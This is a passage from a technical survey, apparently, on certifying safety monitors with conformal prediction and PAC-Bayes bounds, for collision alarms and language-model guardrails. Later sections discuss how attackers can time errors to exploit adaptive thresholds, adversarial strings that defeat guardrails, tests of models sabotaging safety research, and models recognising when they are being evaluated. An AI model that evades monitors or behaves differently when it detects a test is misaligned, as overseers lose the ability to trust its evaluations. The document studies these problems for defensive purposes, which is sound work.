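Both measures ignore how similar two situations are. If every car in use cuts in a hundredth of a second later than in the tests, the total variation distance can be as large as 1, although the change hardly matters. Methods that account for similarity pair each situation in use with a nearby one from the tests. If a situation in use causes a failure, either its partner is within distance r of a failure or the two are more than r apart. Hence

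$$P'(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{some change of at most } r \text{ causes failure}) + \Pr(\text{partners more than } r \text{ apart}).$$

Worst-case scoring bounded the first term at 0.64% for changes of up to half a second. If an adversary can also control 1% of drives completely, the total bound is 1.64%. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance describes this combination of small changes everywhere and large changes in a few cases. Massena and colleagues point to a conformal method by Aolaritei and colleagues that uses this distance.

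A bound on the Wasserstein distance, which Pantazis and Chong used for recorded trajectories, limits only the average separation within pairs. If the two members of a pair differ by a hundredth of a second on average, then by Markov's inequality at most 2% of pairs differ by more than half a second, which is within the 2.64% limit.

The f-divergences, another family of measures of how much two distributions differ, include the KL divergence that Majumdar and colleagues used for robots in changed environments. Gendler and colleagues describe a conformal method by Cauchois and colleagues whose guarantee holds as long as the f-divergence between the score distributions in calibration and in use stays within a set limit. Gendler and colleagues object that such divergences are notoriously difficult to estimate.

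### Setting and checking the limit

These calculations don't determine which limit the team should use. For a machine, engineers can often derive one from physics, as with the limit on an aircraft's thrust. Image researchers mostly choose a radius at which they can compare methods, and that radius is weak evidence of what an attacker would do. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels completely and leaves the others alone, so a small ℓ∞ limit does not cover this attack.

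A radius is also hard to check after deployment, because the defender sees only the altered image, not the original. A limit on Γ is easier to test but impossible to confirm from data alone. If a manoeuvre is clearly more than 100 times as common on the road as in the tests, a Γ of 100 was too low. But a manoeuvre that never appeared in 10,000 tests may have had a probability of zero in testing, and then no finite Γ would allow for its appearance in use.

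The team can measure how people ordinarily behave, such as how quickly drivers react, and set the limit well outside the observed range. This gives some protection against unusual drivers, but someone who wants to cause a crash may not stay within the limit.

For language, even defining the limit is difficult. If an attacker may replace any 5 words in a 100-word message with others from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 2 × 10³¹ possible messages, too many to check one by one. Smoothing can handle some discrete inputs. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025), for example, covers random flips of zeros and ones. But a limit on the number of changed words would still exclude a complete rewrite with the same meaning, which anyone can produce, and allow a single added "not" that reverses the meaning.

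An operator can sometimes enforce a limit instead of estimating one. If unverified accounts can start at most 1% of a chatbot's conversations, and all attackers use such accounts, then τ is at most 0.01. A cap of 100 attempts keeps Γ at or below 100 for an attacker who can only draw situations at random and pick the best. Neither cap would hold against someone who opens many verified accounts. An attacker with a copy of the component can also search offline and then needs only one attempt.

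## When the adversary adapts over time

A guarantee that assumes a limit on what an adversary can change may not hold once the adversary exceeds that limit, and the team may have no good basis for choosing a limit for a system used for years. Methods for arbitrary sequences need no such limit. They adjust the monitor's threshold after each case, using feedback on whether the monitor was right.

### Adjusting the threshold after every outcome

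Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the split conformal procedure but replace the fixed target error rate α with a working rate α_t that changes after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here err_t is 1 if the method made an error on case t and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size that the team chooses.

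For the collision alarm, the cases are unsafe situations and an error is a missed alarm. Suppose the target is 1% and γ is 0.005. Each miss lowers α_t by 0.00495, which raises the distance threshold so that the alarm sounds more readily. Each unsafe situation that the alarm catches raises α_t by 0.00005, so 99 catches cancel one miss. The alarm always sounds if α_t falls below 0, because the threshold is then infinite, and never sounds if α_t rises above 1.

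A larger γ makes the method react faster but makes the threshold swing more. Gibbs and Candès set γ to 0.005 in their experiments because it kept α_t fairly stable while letting it follow visible changes.

In one experiment, researchers predicted the daily volatility of share prices with a 90% coverage target, refitting the prediction model to the latest 1,250 trading days. They examined 12 shares and presented four on which a fixed α clearly failed. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, coverage with a fixed α fell during the 2008 financial crisis. With an adaptive α, coverage stayed near 90% throughout and varied no more than it would with independent errors at a 10% rate. However, the adaptive method's coverage swung much more widely when the researchers used a score that didn't adjust for current volatility.

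In another experiment, they predicted the 2020 US presidential vote in about 3,000 counties, ordered from east to west to imitate how results came in. Coverage with a fixed α dropped sharply where the time zone changed, while coverage with the adaptive version stayed close to 90%.

### Why the average holds for any sequence

The proof first shows that α_t always stays between −γ and 1+γ. Each update moves α_t by less than γ, so it could drop below −γ only by falling when it was already below 0. But when α_t is below 0, the alarm always sounds, so there is no miss and α_t rises. Similarly, when α_t is above 1, every case is a miss, so α_t falls.

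Adding up the first T updates then gives

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

because all the values in between cancel. Rearranging,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

Since α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1+γ, it follows that

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

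The argument involves no probabilities, so it holds even against an adversary who knows the current threshold and picks the next case to suit.

With α = α₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and T = 10,000, the right-hand side is 0.905/50, or about 0.018, so the average error is between 8.2% and 11.8%. This bound also allows for the method being too cautious, so a team that worries only about too many errors can get a tighter limit from the same equation. Because α_{T+1} is at least −γ, the excess over the target is at most (α₁+γ)/(γT), which is 0.0021, so there can be at most 1,021 errors in the 10,000 cases. For the collision alarm with its 1% target, the same calculation gives at most 13 misses in 1,000 unsafe situations.

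*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) nevertheless calls this guarantee weaker than the ordinary conformal one, because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data.

### Coverage at each threshold and within groups

A method can achieve the right average coverage and still be useless. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that a method could reach 90% coverage by predicting every possible label in 90% of cases and no label in the rest. Similarly, a collision alarm with a 1% target could meet it by sounding in 99% of cases and staying silent in the others, regardless of what is on the road.

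Multivalid coverage requires coverage to be close to the target at each threshold level separately. This prevents a system from reaching the target on average by regularly switching between an alarm that always sounds, which misses 0% of collisions, and one that never sounds, which misses 100%. It also requires the right coverage within groups that the team lists in advance, such as night driving and heavy rain, and these groups may overlap.

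The MVP algorithm divides the possible thresholds into buckets, 40 in most of the experiments. For each group and bucket, it keeps a tally of how far coverage has been above or below the target. When a new case arrives, it combines the tallies for the case's groups and looks for two neighbouring buckets, one with too much coverage and one with too little. It then chooses at random between two almost identical thresholds, one on each side of the boundary between these buckets. Both thresholds nearly always give the same result for the new case, but the choice determines which bucket the result counts towards. With the right probabilities, the expected effects on the two tallies cancel, so neither can grow quickly.

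The adversary may know every earlier case and threshold, but must choose the distribution of the next case before the algorithm makes its random choice. The proof also requires that scores rarely fall in the tiny gap between the two thresholds, which the team can ensure by adding a little noise to the scores. For n cases in a given group and bucket, the expected deviation from the target then shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

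The constants in this theorem are so large that, with one group and 40 buckets, the permitted deviation is still above 100 percentage points after 10,000 cases in a single bucket. Bastani and colleagues believe their proof is looser than it needs to be. They also give a simpler version with a better constant but a poor bound for buckets the algorithm seldom uses. For runs of ordinary length, the experiments are therefore more informative than the main theorem.

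One experiment compared MVP with adaptive conformal inference on 5,283 daily prices of shares in the chip maker AMD, with a 90% coverage target. Both methods came close to the target, adaptive conformal inference slightly closer. A second test added noise on every second day, every third day and so on up to every twentieth. MVP stayed near 90% in each of these groups of days. Adaptive conformal inference was still on target overall but fell short in most of the groups, by as much as 10–20%.

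A harder test used scores that rose steadily from 0 to 0.5, so each was higher than any before it. An ordinary conformal threshold would have covered none of them. Adaptive conformal inference reached its target coverage by predicting the widest possible interval in most rounds, so its intervals had an average width of 1.839 out of a maximum of 2. MVP's intervals averaged 0.526, barely more than the average of 0.5 needed to cover every score exactly.

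MVP also did well on data without an adversary. When the researchers calibrated on California incomes and tested on Pennsylvania incomes, its coverage was very close to 90%, while split conformal prediction produced wider intervals than necessary.

Coverage within groups makes it harder for an attacker to concentrate a safety monitor's errors on, say, night driving. But the team has to define the groups in advance, and the monitor must identify which groups a case belongs to before the outcome is known. An attacker can still concentrate errors on a combination of circumstances that the team didn't list.

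### A safety filter that moves its switching point

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the adaptive rule to a complete safety filter called ACoFi. A neural network gives each proposed action a safety value, which is roughly how far the car will stay from the nearest obstacle if the fallback policy takes over after that action. An ordinary filter switches to the fallback when the value is below a fixed threshold. ACoFi adds a margin to the threshold and keeps adjusting that margin.

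After each step, the filter can use the new camera image to recalculate the value of the action it has just taken. If the new value is lower, the network overestimated safety by the difference. The filter records these differences and sets the margin at their 1−α_t quantile. An overestimate larger than the margin counts as an error, which lowers α_t and so tends to widen the margin. If α_t becomes too small, the margin is infinite and the fallback takes over.

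The theorem guarantees that, in the long run, the network's new safety estimate is lower than the bound the filter calculated one step earlier in at most a fraction α of steps. The filter can always check for such errors because it needs only the network's next estimate, not whether a crash would have occurred. But the same network produces both the prediction and the value used to check it. If it rates a dangerous approach as safe at every step, successive estimates agree, and the filter records no error until the measured distance to the obstacle is already small. The theorem therefore doesn't limit the rate of collisions.

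Huriot and colleagues also conclude that at least 1−α of the steps under the ordinary task policy will satisfy the safety constraint. This doesn't follow, because the theorem averages over all steps, including those controlled by the fallback. In one of their tests, α was 20% and the task policy controlled about 576 of 1,000 steps. If all 200 permitted errors fell on the task policy's steps, about 35% of those steps would have errors.

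The first test used a simulated car that had to steer past two obstacles to a goal, guided by overhead images. The researchers tested the car under training conditions and with random disturbances to its speed, steering or both, averaging over 16 runs in each case. In the second test, a car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, drove among fixed and movable obstacles for 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. The table gives the share of steps on which the learned safety value was below the required level, with ACoFi's α set to 20%.

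| Test | Task policy alone | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car, training conditions | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| First car, random speed | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| First car, random steering | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| First car, both disturbances | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Safety Gymnasium car | 28.7% | 14.0% | 3.6% |

These rates are far below 20%, so the theorem doesn't explain them. A violation here also means a low value from the learned network, not a collision. Under training conditions, ACoFi used the fallback for more than twice as many steps as the fixed threshold did, and a stricter fixed threshold might have achieved some of the same improvement. The Safety Gymnasium result is stronger evidence, since both filters used the fallback for 42% to 44% of steps. However, the car reached only about 1.2 goals per run with either filter, compared with 5.9 without one.

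### What a long-run average permits

An adversary can choose when the permitted errors happen. Suppose the collision alarm has 999 calibration scores, a 1% target, α₁ = 0.01 and γ = 0.005. An attacker first creates 2,000 unsafe situations the alarm catches easily. This raises α_t from 0.01 to 0.11 and lowers the threshold from the 990th smallest score to the 890th. The attacker then switches to collisions the alarm fails to predict, and can cause 23 consecutive misses before the alarm starts sounding constantly. The miss rate over the whole period is 1.1%, which is within the guarantee. A long run of easy traffic followed by a sudden change in conditions could have the same effect without an attacker.

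The team can prevent this by capping α_t at its starting value. The upper limit on misses still holds, since the cap can only lower α_t. There can also be at most two misses in a row. But after two misses in a row, the alarm sounds in every situation until it has caught 18 more potential collisions. If one situation in 200 is unsafe, this takes about 3,600 situations, and drivers may have switched the alarm off by then.

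The update also requires the true outcome, which an intervention can hide. If the filter brakes, nobody finds out whether the car would otherwise have crashed. A team that updates α_t only after actual collisions records misses but no catches, so α_t keeps falling until the alarm always sounds. Counting every alarm as a catch lets false alarms push α_t up. Suppose one situation in 200 is unsafe and 11% of safe situations set off an alarm. The monitor could then miss 23% of the unsafe situations while its recorded miss rate was 1%.

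Gibbs and Candès developed their method for outcomes that arrive after every step, and they list delayed outcomes as an open problem. A team could sometimes withhold the intervention to see what happens, but this is unacceptable if the result might be a crash. It could also simulate the rest of the drive, but the guarantee would then apply to simulated outcomes. The outcome is easier to determine when the filter blocks a written message, because a reviewer can read the message and judge whether it was harmful.

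Finally, the method learns from errors, so it can't prevent the first one. If each missed alarm leads to a fatal crash, a 1% miss rate over 1,000 unsafe situations means about ten deadly crashes. The team could also count near misses as errors, such as another car coming within two metres without an alarm. Ordinary near misses would then raise the threshold before anyone was hurt. An attacker could still cause a collision with no near miss beforehand.

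### Online PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds can also cover cases that arrive one at a time from a source that reacts to what happened before. For a policy w, let p_t(w) be the chance that it fails in situation t, given everything that happened earlier, and let F_t(w) be 1 if it does fail and 0 otherwise. The team fixes a prior P_t before situation t arrives and may choose the posterior Q_t afterwards. In online learning, P_t is often the previous posterior, so the KL divergence measures only the latest update. For any positive number λ fixed in advance, with confidence 1−β,

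$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{Q_t}[p_t] \le \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{Q_t}[F_t] + \frac{\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)+\ln(1/\beta)}{\lambda T} + \frac{\lambda}{8}.$$

The proof resembles the one for i.i.d. data. For each policy, Hoeffding's lemma shows that the expected value of $e^{\lambda(p_t-F_t)-\lambda^2/8}$, given the past, is at most 1. This bound still holds after averaging over P_t, because the team fixed P_t beforehand. The product of these averages over all T steps also has an expected value of at most 1, however the adversary uses the past. Markov's inequality and one change of measure per step complete the proof.

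Suppose the driving agent's policies fail in 0.03% of 10,000 situations on average and the divergences add up to 50. At β = 0.001, with a well-chosen λ, the limit is 5.4%. The corresponding square-root bound for i.i.d. data gave 5.6%, so allowing the distribution to change doesn't raise the limit. If the team instead records how each policy performs before updating it, every situation is a fresh test, so the divergences are zero and the limit falls to 1.9%.

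However, the new bound limits only the average risk in the situations that the agent has already faced, not the risk in the next one, which the adversary can make as different as it likes. If the adversary leaves nothing to chance in picking each situation, p_t equals F_t every time, and the bound provides no information beyond the observed failure rate.

### When people respond to the filter

Ordinary users also change their behaviour in response to a safety component. For example, a chatbot user may rephrase a request that the filter refused. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that one can't judge an AI system's outputs without considering how people respond to them over time. The certificate the team calculated before deployment is based on how people behaved without the filter.

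*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies what conformal prediction can guarantee when deploying a predictor changes the data. In its model, each predictor f produces its own distribution of cases, D(f). Retraining on the new data changes f, which changes the data again, and the process may settle at an equilibrium where retraining no longer changes the predictor. The goal is for the prediction sets to have the right coverage at that equilibrium.

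The result depends on a sensitivity L, which limits how strongly people react. If two predictors are a distance d apart, the total variation distance between the distributions they produce is at most L·d. In a lending example, a bank that moves its credit threshold slightly affects only the applicants whose decision changes. L is then the effect of a loan on the chance of default, multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any credit score.

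If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible but needs about 1/(1−L)² times as much data as it would without feedback, which is 4 times as much for L = 0.5 and 100 times for L = 0.9. More data is needed because feedback magnifies small errors. Suppose the predictor is a single number θ, the estimated probability of some event, and the true probability is a + Lθ. At equilibrium the two are equal, so θ = a/(1−L). With L = 0.9, an error of one percentage point in estimating a becomes an error of ten points in θ at equilibrium.

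If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the right coverage and informative prediction sets in every such environment, however much data it has. To prove this, Mahrous and Di Pietro describe two environments. In one, the true probability is always slightly above the prediction, so retraining pushes the prediction up to almost 1. In the other, it is always slightly below, so the prediction ends up near 0. For any number of samples, they can make the difference between the environments too small to detect. The only informative answers at equilibrium are "yes" in the first environment and "no" in the second, so a method that can't tell them apart must sometimes be wrong or give the uninformative answer "yes or no".

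L depends on how one measures the distance between predictors, so the value 1 isn't a universal limit. For an alarm threshold, L would differ between feet and metres. In the proof, the predictor is a probability, which fixes the scale.

Their positive result suggests a practical procedure. The team deploys the predictor, collects data, retrains and repeats until the predictor is close to equilibrium. It then fixes the predictor and calibrates on fresh data collected while that version is in use. If the fixed predictor is within ε of equilibrium, coverage at equilibrium falls short of the target by at most Lε, because the data distributions under the fixed and equilibrium predictors differ by at most Lε in total variation.

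Mahrous and Di Pietro tested this on a public credit-scoring data set, with simulated applicants who adjusted their details to get a better score. As this manipulation grew stronger, the coverage of conformal sets calibrated on the original data fell well below 90%. Retraining and recalibrating kept coverage close to 90% but made the intervals markedly wider. In simpler simulations, the amount of data needed grew as 1/(1−L)².

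In the model, the distribution of cases depends on the predictor, but not on the conformal threshold that the team calibrates afterwards. This matters for a collision alarm because the threshold determines when the alarm sounds, and drivers respond to that timing. The final calibration could therefore change their behaviour again. The model also assumes that people always respond to a given predictor in the same way, whereas an attacker may keep finding better responses.

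### When a new policy causes the shift

The system's own policy can also change the distribution. If a team retrains its driving agent to merge more boldly, the agent will get into situations that the old one avoided. This shift is easier to handle because the team can calculate how likely each policy is to take each action. *Conformal Policy Control* uses these probabilities to decide how far a new policy may depart from an old one that is known to be safe enough.

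The method caps the ratio of the new policy's probability to the safe policy's for each action. If the safe policy chooses an action with probability 1% and the cap is 5, the new policy may choose it with probability at most 5%, before rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1. A cap near zero returns the safe policy, and a very high one leaves the new policy unchanged.

To set the cap, the method takes recorded cases from the safe policy and gives more weight to actions that the capped policy would take more often. The weighted average loss, plus an allowance for the worst possible loss in the next case, estimates the capped policy's risk. The search starts close to the safe policy and raises the cap until this estimate would exceed the target α. If losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss is at most

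$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where ε measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one calibration case were different. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.24. This is a marginal guarantee, and it requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute in practice. The researchers approximate them.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. The cap kept the share of invalid proposals under control, and with α set somewhat above 0.6 the search found slightly better solutions than it did without the cap, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. A 60% failure rate does no harm in a computer search, but it would be useless as a safety limit. In other experiments,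 an algorithm chose training data for three prediction tasks. With α at 0.2, the method controlled the violation rate and the predictions still improved.

A team using this method for driving would have to apply the cap to the whole drive rather than to each decision. If the new policy can make each of 100 decisions 1.1 times as likely, it can make that sequence of decisions nearly 14,000 times as likely.

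The guarantee also assumes that the rest of the world responds to each action as it did before. If other drivers start cutting in more often because they have learned that the new agent gives way, the recorded cases no longer show how risky the agent's actions are.

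## Language-model monitors and guardrails

The proofs behind conformal prediction, scenario optimisation and PAC-Bayes bounds don't depend on whether a component's input is vehicle states or text. A team can set the threshold of a chatbot's harmful-output classifier the same way it would set a collision alarm's. Text data is harder to work with, because it is harder to say what counts as one case and whether that case was a failure, and because an attacker can write almost anything.

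### One sample and its label

A chatbot's monitor can check every sentence, but sentences from one conversation are not independent samples, just as decisions from one drive are not. Depending on what the guarantee covers, one sample might be a prompt with its response, a whole conversation, or an agent's task with all its tool calls.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer on one run may get a harmful one on the next. If a team runs 1,000 prompts ten times each, it has 1,000 independent samples, not 10,000.

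Automated testing complicates the count further. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. A second model simulated the user and the results of tool calls. It could also roll the conversation back and try again, so one scenario could produce several branches. It often did this after the tested model refused or remarked that the scenario looked like a test. The paper reports the outcome on the last branch, on any branch, and averaged over branches. For a certificate against an attacker who can retry, a scenario should count as a failure if any branch fails.

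Somebody then has to label each sample. Human experts are slow and expensive, so teams often use a language model as a judge. In the sabotage tests, an automated grader flagged some runs. People reviewed a subset of these, and every flag they checked was a false alarm.

### How a judge's errors change the bound

Let R be the true failure rate, TPR the share of failures that the judge flags, and FPR the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags a fraction

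$$R_J = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,R.$$

Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good responses. It then flags 2.88% of responses from a model that fails 1% of the time, and 2% of responses from a model that never fails.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this equation into a test. They estimate the judge's two rates on a small set of human-labelled responses, apply the judge to a much larger set, and certify the model if the judge flags few enough of those responses. The cut-off allows for error in both estimates.

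That allowance can make the test much harder to pass. Suppose the team has 10,000 judge labels and 1,000 human labels, including 10 failures, and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a model that fails 1% of the time. With the judge described above, the formula gives a cut-off of 2.09%, so a model needs a true failure rate of about 0.1% to have an even chance of passing. The team would do better to use only the human labels. The binomial bound would then allow four failures, and a model that fails 0.4% of the time would pass 63% of the time. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge helps, which for that model requires the judge's false positive rate to be below about 0.1%.

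Feng and colleagues tested the method on two collections of toxic comments and on SafeRLHF, a set of prompts and responses labelled for safety. Judge labels helped when the judge was accurate, but prediction-powered inference, another way to combine the two kinds of label, usually did better. They claim to control the chance of a false certificate for finite samples, but their theorem adds an error term that shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, including the number of human-labelled failures. With 10 such failures, that term may not be small. They acknowledge that their normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a remedy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two kinds of data to estimate the failure rate by constrained maximum likelihood.

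As an exact alternative, people can check every response that the judge flags, which removes the false positives. If they confirm 3 failures in 10,000 responses, the binomial upper limit on the rate of confirmed failures is 0.13% at β = 0.001. The team then divides this limit by a lower limit on the TPR to account for failures that the judge missed. If the judge catches all of 31 randomly sampled failures, the TPR is at least 80% at the same β, and the upper limit on the true failure rate becomes 0.16%, with 99.8% confidence overall.

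Some language-model judges give ratings instead of pass/fail labels. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) puts conformal intervals around the ratings of three such judges, combines the intervals, and recalibrates the result on separate data. The intervals are meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time. Liu tested the method on summaries, using the average of three people's ratings as the truth, and on reasoning problems. Among the existing conformal methods Liu compared, those with the narrowest intervals often had coverage below 85%, and those that reliably reached 90% had the widest intervals.

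The final calibration used 10% of each data set, or about 20 examples for the reasoning problems. Under the Beta law for conformal coverage, true coverage averages just over 90% with calibration sets of that size, but it falls below 85% for about 18% of them. The guarantee also concerns the rating of a single text, so it doesn't bound how often the rated model fails.

### Thresholds for harmful output

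*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a whole procedure for generating text. While a language model writes, a separate guardrail model checks each claim (roughly a sentence). If a claim looks unsafe, the system deletes it and writes another. After too many failed attempts, it randomly changes the language model's internal state to get something different.

The certificate is an upper limit on the system's average risk at one fixed setting, computed from calibration prompts. The paper calls this conformal, but it is a holdout test for a score between 0 and 1, closely related to the binomial bound. The theorem is stated for the risk of an individual output, but its proof supports only a limit on the average. A second theorem certifies several settings by dividing the permitted error probability among them. With a target of 10%, the measured average risk was below the target for every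 setting tested.

The "risk" in these results is 1 minus the probability that the guardrail model assigns to "safe". The same model selects which claims to delete and scores what remains, so if it misclassifies harmful text as safe, the error affects both steps. Kang and colleagues have therefore certified only the guardrail's scores for outputs on two public sets of attack prompts, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. To bound actual harm, a team would need human labels for a random sample of the outputs.

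*ConformalGuard* (2026) sets a phishing detector's threshold using only messages known to be legitimate. Each new message gets a p-value, roughly the share of legitimate messages that look at least as suspicious, and the detector can act when this value is at most α. This limits false alarms on average but does not limit missed phishing, and the paper warns that the p-value is not the probability that a message is phishing.

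Attackers don't write the legitimate messages, so they can't break this guarantee by changing their tactics. They can still write messages that the detector rates as harmless.

Many systems use several models in sequence, with a small monitor that passes difficult cases to a larger one. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses conformal risk control to calibrate the switch between a primary model and a more cautious "guardian". *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that guarantees for individual stages don't by themselves provide a guarantee for the whole system. For example, a large monitor with a 1% error rate on all traffic could have a 20% error rate on the difficult cases it receives from the small one. Developers have to calibrate the large monitor on those cases and then add up the errors from both stages.

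### Unsupported claims and unanswered questions

Conformal filtering tries to remove false statements from an answer. A program splits the answer into separate claims, scores how well a reference text supports each one, and deletes those that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, developers find the lowest value for each calibration question at which every remaining claim is true, then choose the value at the usual conformal rank. This guarantees that, for a new question, all the remaining claims are true with probability at least 1−α. Each sample is therefore a question with its whole answer.

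An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. If the target is 90% and the filter deletes everything in 60% of answers, the permitted errors (10% of all answers) could make up a quarter of the non-empty answers.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on short biographies, mathematics problems and search-engine questions. Each question came with reference material meant to be sufficient to answer it, and a small language model, which the researchers checked against human labels, classified claims as true or false. At strict targets, the filters left many answers empty. Small models trained to check whether one text supports another scored claims as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

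The guarantee also failed when the calibration data did not match the test data. With a threshold calibrated on claims written by GPT-4, the share of fully true answers from other models could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Replacing some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones had a similar effect. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty because the scores did not separate these claims from true ones. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies the same trade-off for answers that draw on several rounds of document search.

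Instead of deleting claims, a model can decline to answer when its uncertainty is above a calibrated threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) shows that changing the prompt can invalidate that threshold. When the researchers reworded the prompt in formal language and kept the old threshold, the risk was 7.8%, within the 10% limit. When they asked the model to reason step by step, its uncertainty scores changed, and with the old threshold it gave many answers it should have withheld. Recalibrating on a few hundred labelled examples brought the risk down to 6.7%. A developer who edits the system prompt may therefore need to recalibrate.

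Some work tunes the threshold on a held-out set without offering a guarantee. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), for example, explicitly disclaims conformal validity.

### Choosing prompts and adjusting large models

A system prompt is text that the developer puts before every conversation, and changing it is an easy way to change a model's behaviour. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) tests each candidate prompt on a sample of user queries. It returns the prompts whose risk, such as the average toxicity of the responses, is below a chosen limit with a stated confidence. The developer can then pick the one that performed best. The guarantee covers only queries from the same source as the sample, so the sample has to represent real users' queries.

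PAC-Bayes theory can also certify a choice of prompt, however many weights the model has. If 1,000 candidate prompts have equal prior probability and the chosen one fails in 3 of 10,000 conversations, the upper limit on its failure rate at β = 0.001 is 0.29%, the same as for choosing among 1,000 driving policies. Applying the binomial bound to all 1,000 prompts, each at β/1,000, gives a tighter limit of 0.21%.

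The limit rises quickly when a program searches over all possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 50,000⁵⁰ prompts of 50 tokens. If the prior treats them as equally likely, the KL divergence is 541 and the limit is 5.6%. A prior that favours natural-sounding text would give a lower limit for a natural-sounding prompt.

Fine-tuning is harder to certify because tiny changes to a billion weights can add up to a large divergence from the prior. Pretraining data drawn from much of the internet may also include a public benchmark, and a prior centred on the pretrained model would then depend on the test data.

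The team can avoid counting a model's weights by combining existing detectors. Suppose ten detectors each score a message and the guardrail blocks it if a weighted sum of the scores reaches 1. The team chooses the ten weights in the sum to minimise its average over a fixed set of harmless messages, while requiring it to reach 1 for every sampled harmful message. This is a convex scenario program with ten variables. With 3,260 harmful messages that the detectors weren't trained on, the miss rate is at most 1% at a β of one in a million, even if each detector has billions of weights of its own. The Pick-to-Learn loop also avoids counting a model's weights, but its repeated retraining is slow for a large model.

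### Red-team prompts as a sample

To bound the rate of missed attacks, developers need a distribution of attacks. They usually get it from red-teaming, in which people or programs write prompts meant to make the system misbehave. These prompts reflect who the developer hired and which tricks were known at the time. Prompts from the same person or program tend to be similar, so 1,000 prompts from ten people may contain little more information than ten independent samples.

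Kang and colleagues made their prompts harder by adding strings of characters that a program had optimised to defeat the language model alone, without the guardrail. An attacker facing the complete system would optimise the strings against the model and guardrail together.

Attackers also see refusals and revise their prompts, so they should need fewer attempts than someone who searches at random. Defences that do well on a fixed set of attacks generally do much worse against attackers who adapt to them.

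A team can account for some of an attacker's adaptation by treating the whole attack campaign as the unit of sampling. It recruits attackers at random from a defined population, gives each a day with the finished system, and counts a campaign as successful if any prompt succeeds. If none of 299 campaigns succeeds, the team can say with 95% confidence that another attacker from that population has at most a 1% chance of succeeding within a day. The system must not change between campaigns. The bound covers adaptation within the day, but real attackers may have more time or better tools.

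Checking an entire region of inputs would avoid the need for a sample. Kezins, Ekka and Berrang (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, did this for three toxicity classifiers they had trained, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew convex shapes around the classifiers' internal representations of known harmful prompts and used a solver to search inside for points the classifier would pass as harmless. The solver found such points in every box-shaped region they tried, even though the classifiers had high test scores. But a point in this internal space need not correspond to any text a person could type, so these points may not be usable as attacks.

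### Models that recognise a test

In Bajcsy and Fisac's game, the human is the adversary. The model under test could also be the adversary, if it behaves well in tests and differently in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested or used.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts was a test. Of these, 413 came from evaluations and 333 from real use. They measured the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random evaluation transcript a higher "test" score than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

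These figures imply a minimum difference between the two sets of transcripts. If two distributions are at a total variation distance of τ, no classifier can achieve an AUROC above

$$\tfrac12 + \tau - \tfrac{\tau^2}{2}.$$

An AUROC of 0.89 therefore requires τ to be at least 0.53, and an AUROC of 0.76 requires at least 0.31. The failure rate in use can exceed the rate in tests by up to τ, so at an AUROC of 0.89, a team that relied on the distance τ alone could not certify a limit below 53%. If tests and use were exchangeable, τ would be zero.

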